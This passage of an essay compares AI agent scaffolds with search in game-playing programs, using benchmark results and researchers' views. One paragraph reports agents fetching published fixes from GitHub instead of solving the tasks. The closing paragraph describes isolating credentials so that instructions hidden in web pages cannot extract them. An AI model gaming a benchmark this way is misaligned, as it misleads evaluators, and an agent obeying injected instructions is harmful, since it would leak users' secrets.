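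The computer scientist Richard Sutton offers the other reading. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. On this view, search survived in chess because it is one of these general methods, so its survival does not support scaffolds that encode how people think a task should be done. Sutton closes by calling for agents that can make discoveries themselves, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

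Sutton uses chess as an example and credits the 1997 defeat of Kasparov to massive, deep search. He leaves out Deep Blue's largely hand-designed evaluation, which took up most of its builders' time before the rematch. The later history fits his argument better, because learning replaced hand-designed evaluations while programs kept using search.

Sutton's distinction suggests sorting the parts of a scaffold by whether they do more with more computation. A loop that writes a program, runs the tests and tries again will solve more problems with ten times the computation. An instruction to write a plan under five headings has the same effect however much computation is available. The game record supports keeping the loop, but it offers either no evidence about the instruction or some evidence against it. Stockfish's pruning rules don't fit neatly into either category. They are human guesses,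 but they lasted because they reduce the computation that search needs and because Fishtest measures whether each one helps.

### Noam Brown's view

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and now works on reasoning models at OpenAI, has argued for more computation during play and less scaffolding. In his 2023 interview with Imbue, he expected "huge, huge gains" from a general way to use extra computation when answering, but noted that the methods for poker and Go, including his own, were specific to those games. He later made the same argument for more computation with a poker example, claiming that 20 seconds of thinking helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger.

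In a 2025 interview with Latent Space, he described scaffolds as a crutch and said "the ideal harness is no harness". His main evidence was the recent shift to reasoning models. Before them, developers built elaborate systems that called a model such as GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same work from a plain question, and adding those systems often made their answers worse. He expected scaffolds around reasoning models to become unnecessary in the same way, along with routers, which send each question to a cheaper or a stronger model.

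Brown agreed that scaffolds bring real gains now and warned developers only against spending six months on one that a new model might make useless. His 2026 lecture slides list OpenAI's o1 as working for seconds, o3 for minutes and the company's olympiad model for hours, while scaffolds keep models working for days or weeks.

In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he also warned that running a model five times and having a judge pick the best answer will score higher than a single run, but the advantage may vanish if the single run gets five times as much computation. As an OpenAI employee, he has an interest in the view that better models will replace other companies' scaffolds, but comparing methods at equal computation is still sound. Unequal computation was also a problem when chess programmers compared AlphaZero with Stockfish.

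### What search relied on

Search in chess and Go had four advantages: an exact simulator that takes little compute, a clear result, few legal moves, and trials that can be undone without consequences. Agent tasks vary in how many of these advantages they have.

| Setting | What a trial shows | How to tell success | Can the agent undo a trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The exact next position | The rules | Yes |
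| Proof in Lean | Exactly what remains to be proved | Lean checks the proof | Yes |
| Code with tests | The program's real behaviour | Tests, which may be incomplete | Yes, in a separate copy |
| Open web tasks | A page that may change | Often a person's judgment | Sometimes |
| Work with people | One person's reply | Judgment, often much later | Rarely |

A chess program has an exact simulator, so it can look twenty plies ahead without misplacing a piece. An agent planning a series of steps on the web has to predict what is on pages it has not opened. If it predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, it will get a whole ten-step plan right only about 60 percent of the time. An agent writing code or formal proofs can avoid this problem by running each step and checking the result.

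Suppose an agent writes ten versions of a program, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, and keeps one that passes the tests. With perfect tests, it ends up with a correct program 89 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the wrong versions also pass, the figure falls to about 45 percent, and writing a hundred versions hardly raises it. More search can't make up for a bad test, just as searching a million positions a move did not correct KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones.

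Many tasks have no test. An engineer at Anthropic describes this problem in web page design, where agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. The engineer got better results from a separate agent that opened each page and criticised it, using written criteria and instructions to be sceptical. That agent was also a language model and still lenient, so its score was closer to a learned evaluation than to a checkmate.

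Games allow few legal moves at each turn, whereas a language agent can write almost anything at each step. The model therefore has to propose a handful of candidates, as AlphaZero's policy does, and the search can't try a good idea that the model never proposes.

In the Latent Space interview, Brown thought it fair to let a model call a tool that checks whether a chess move is legal. He objected to letting it make an illegal move and take it back, because a robot that breaks something can't undo the action. Software agents can undo some actions, such as editing a copy of a program, but not others, such as sending an email.

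Even programming is less closed than a board game such as chess, where a program can't get around the problem by looking up a published solution. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had internet access, and in 71 percent of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

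ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares how many actions the agent needs with how many people need. In September 2026, the benchmark's organizers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
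|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter than with the maximum setting in the standard harness. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

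OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with a weaker model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The benchmark's original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. So the model had to work out the game again on each turn, although OpenAI had trained it to work with access to its earlier reasoning.

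These results show that a scaffold can greatly change a score, but they don't support building human know-how into scaffolds. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about puzzles. It restores the conditions in which the model learned to work, much as a larger memory table would have helped Stockfish in its first match against AlphaZero. The comparison also covers only one benchmark, whose games ARC Prize describes as deterministic and closed-ended.

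The two figures also show how easily a scaffold's effect can be mistaken for a better model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes a competing scaffold, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95 percent with its product and 30.16 percent without it. This claim deserves less weight than the organizers' tests because Strands is reporting on its own software.

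In a third scaffold, Astra could run code, and it built something close to an old-fashioned game program. It wrote software to read the board, model the rules, search and plan. For one maze game with moving guards, it began with a maze solver, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. Explicit search was useful again, but this time the model wrote the search program without a person having to design it in advance.

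### One model in several scaffolds

Most comparisons of scaffolds run each combination of model and scaffold once, which is risky because agents are inconsistent. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, differed by up to 6 percentage points. They therefore repeated many runs unchanged when they tested seven models in the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode. The table gives the result of each run for three of the models on the 45 hardest problems.

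| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

No scaffold led consistently, and switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many problems as rerunning the same one, 13 percent in the median case. The choice of model mattered far more. A few differences between scaffolds were real. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with one DeepSeek model, but trailed both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model on the easier problems. Many of the Qwen model's answers hit the output length limit, and OpenCode did not continue them. Claude Code, with its much larger apparatus, and mini-SWE-agent, with its single command line, differed by only 0.2 points on the easier problems, averaged over four models.

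Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested tree search with agents that had 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for past public competitions. They counted how often a result would have earned a medal. Giving the model a command line and files instead of a chat window brought the largest gain by far. The researchers then added an outside program that chose which earlier attempt to improve, and compared four methods of choosing. The program always continued the latest attempt, always continued the best one, started afresh each time, or used a rule like AlphaZero's that balances promising attempts against neglected ones. No method was significantly better than any other.

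A single long session, in which the model decided what to try next, earned medals more often than all four. On a smaller set of tasks, the single session also did better than a team of three agents that could message one another, winning medals 55.7 percent of the time compared with 33.3 percent for the team. With the open model GLM 5.2, the plain session reached 62.5 percent, compared with 47.1 percent for the best published scaffold the researchers tested.

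These tasks differ from chess in two ways that may explain the result. First, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for one training move, while an attempt here could take up to six hours. A rule based on visit counts has little data after a few attempts, so the model's judgment about what to try matters more. Second, the validation score that guides the search is noisy. When every attempt started afresh, the result the agent picked ranked 6.8 percentile points below the best one it had produced. Exact feedback therefore remained essential, as it did in games, but the model now chose what to try.

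The systems had equal time budgets but used different amounts of computation. With GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 a run for the plain session and $2 for one rival, although rented hardware cost more than model use in both cases. Brilliantov and colleagues may also have tuned their own system more carefully than the others. With the smallest model, Gemma 4 31B, a scaffold with a built-in tree search had the higher average, though the difference could be due to chance.

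Other evidence conflicts on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published SWE-bench results, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent in different scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6. The range may have narrowed partly because scores were closer to the benchmark's maximum. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a gap of almost 10 points between scaffolds for Opus 4.5. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models and seven scaffolds and found that stronger models varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success, but it found almost no such pattern when it counted only full marks.

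*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) gives the clearest contrary result. It tested three scaffolds on five models, with predictions fixed in advance, using GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. Scaffolds changed one model's score by as much as 28 points. Against the prediction, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds on harder questions. A scaffold with several agents helped the Anthropic models on those questions, but not the other models. Structure can therefore help strong models, and a test on programming problems does not settle how much it helps on other tasks.

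### Parts that faded and parts that stayed

Anthropic's engineers have found parts of their own scaffolds unnecessary with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it neared the limit of its context window, so the scaffold periodically cleared the window and passed notes to a fresh agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 no longer finished early and that the resets had become "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineer who built the design critic also stopped dividing long programming jobs into sprints. The engineer kept a planning agent, because without it the model attempted too little, and kept a checking agent for work near the limit of the model's ability. These were the engineer's own judgments of a few applications, without repeated runs.

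Developers can also keep a tool and give the model control over it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6's accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark rose from 45.3 to 61.6 percent when it could write code to filter its tools' output.

Scaffolds that give an agent memory seem likely to stay useful longer than those that supervise it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that parts that compensate for a model's weakness tend to become unnecessary, while any task longer than the context window will need some scaffold. An experiment in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives limited support. With a small model, removing either a file of lessons from earlier runs or a running record of the work clearly lowered scores, but removing most of the rules that constrained the model's behavior made no measurable difference.

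People may also stop writing scaffolds by hand. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an automated procedure that revised the scaffold around Gemini 3.5 Flash and raised its average score from 72.4 to 80.8. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) expects future language models to be scaffolds themselves, for example programs in which a model calls copies of itself to handle long texts. Training already ties models to their scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. Similarly, Stockfish's developers tuned its search to fit its network.

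The game record offers little guidance on the parts of a scaffold that limit what an agent can do, because a chess program can only choose legal moves and needs no such limits. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens outside the environment where the model's code runs, so that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can't make the agent reveal them. Anthropic notes that restricting what a token allows is a weaker protection, because it relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with the token. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, so keeping credentials outside the environment becomes more useful.
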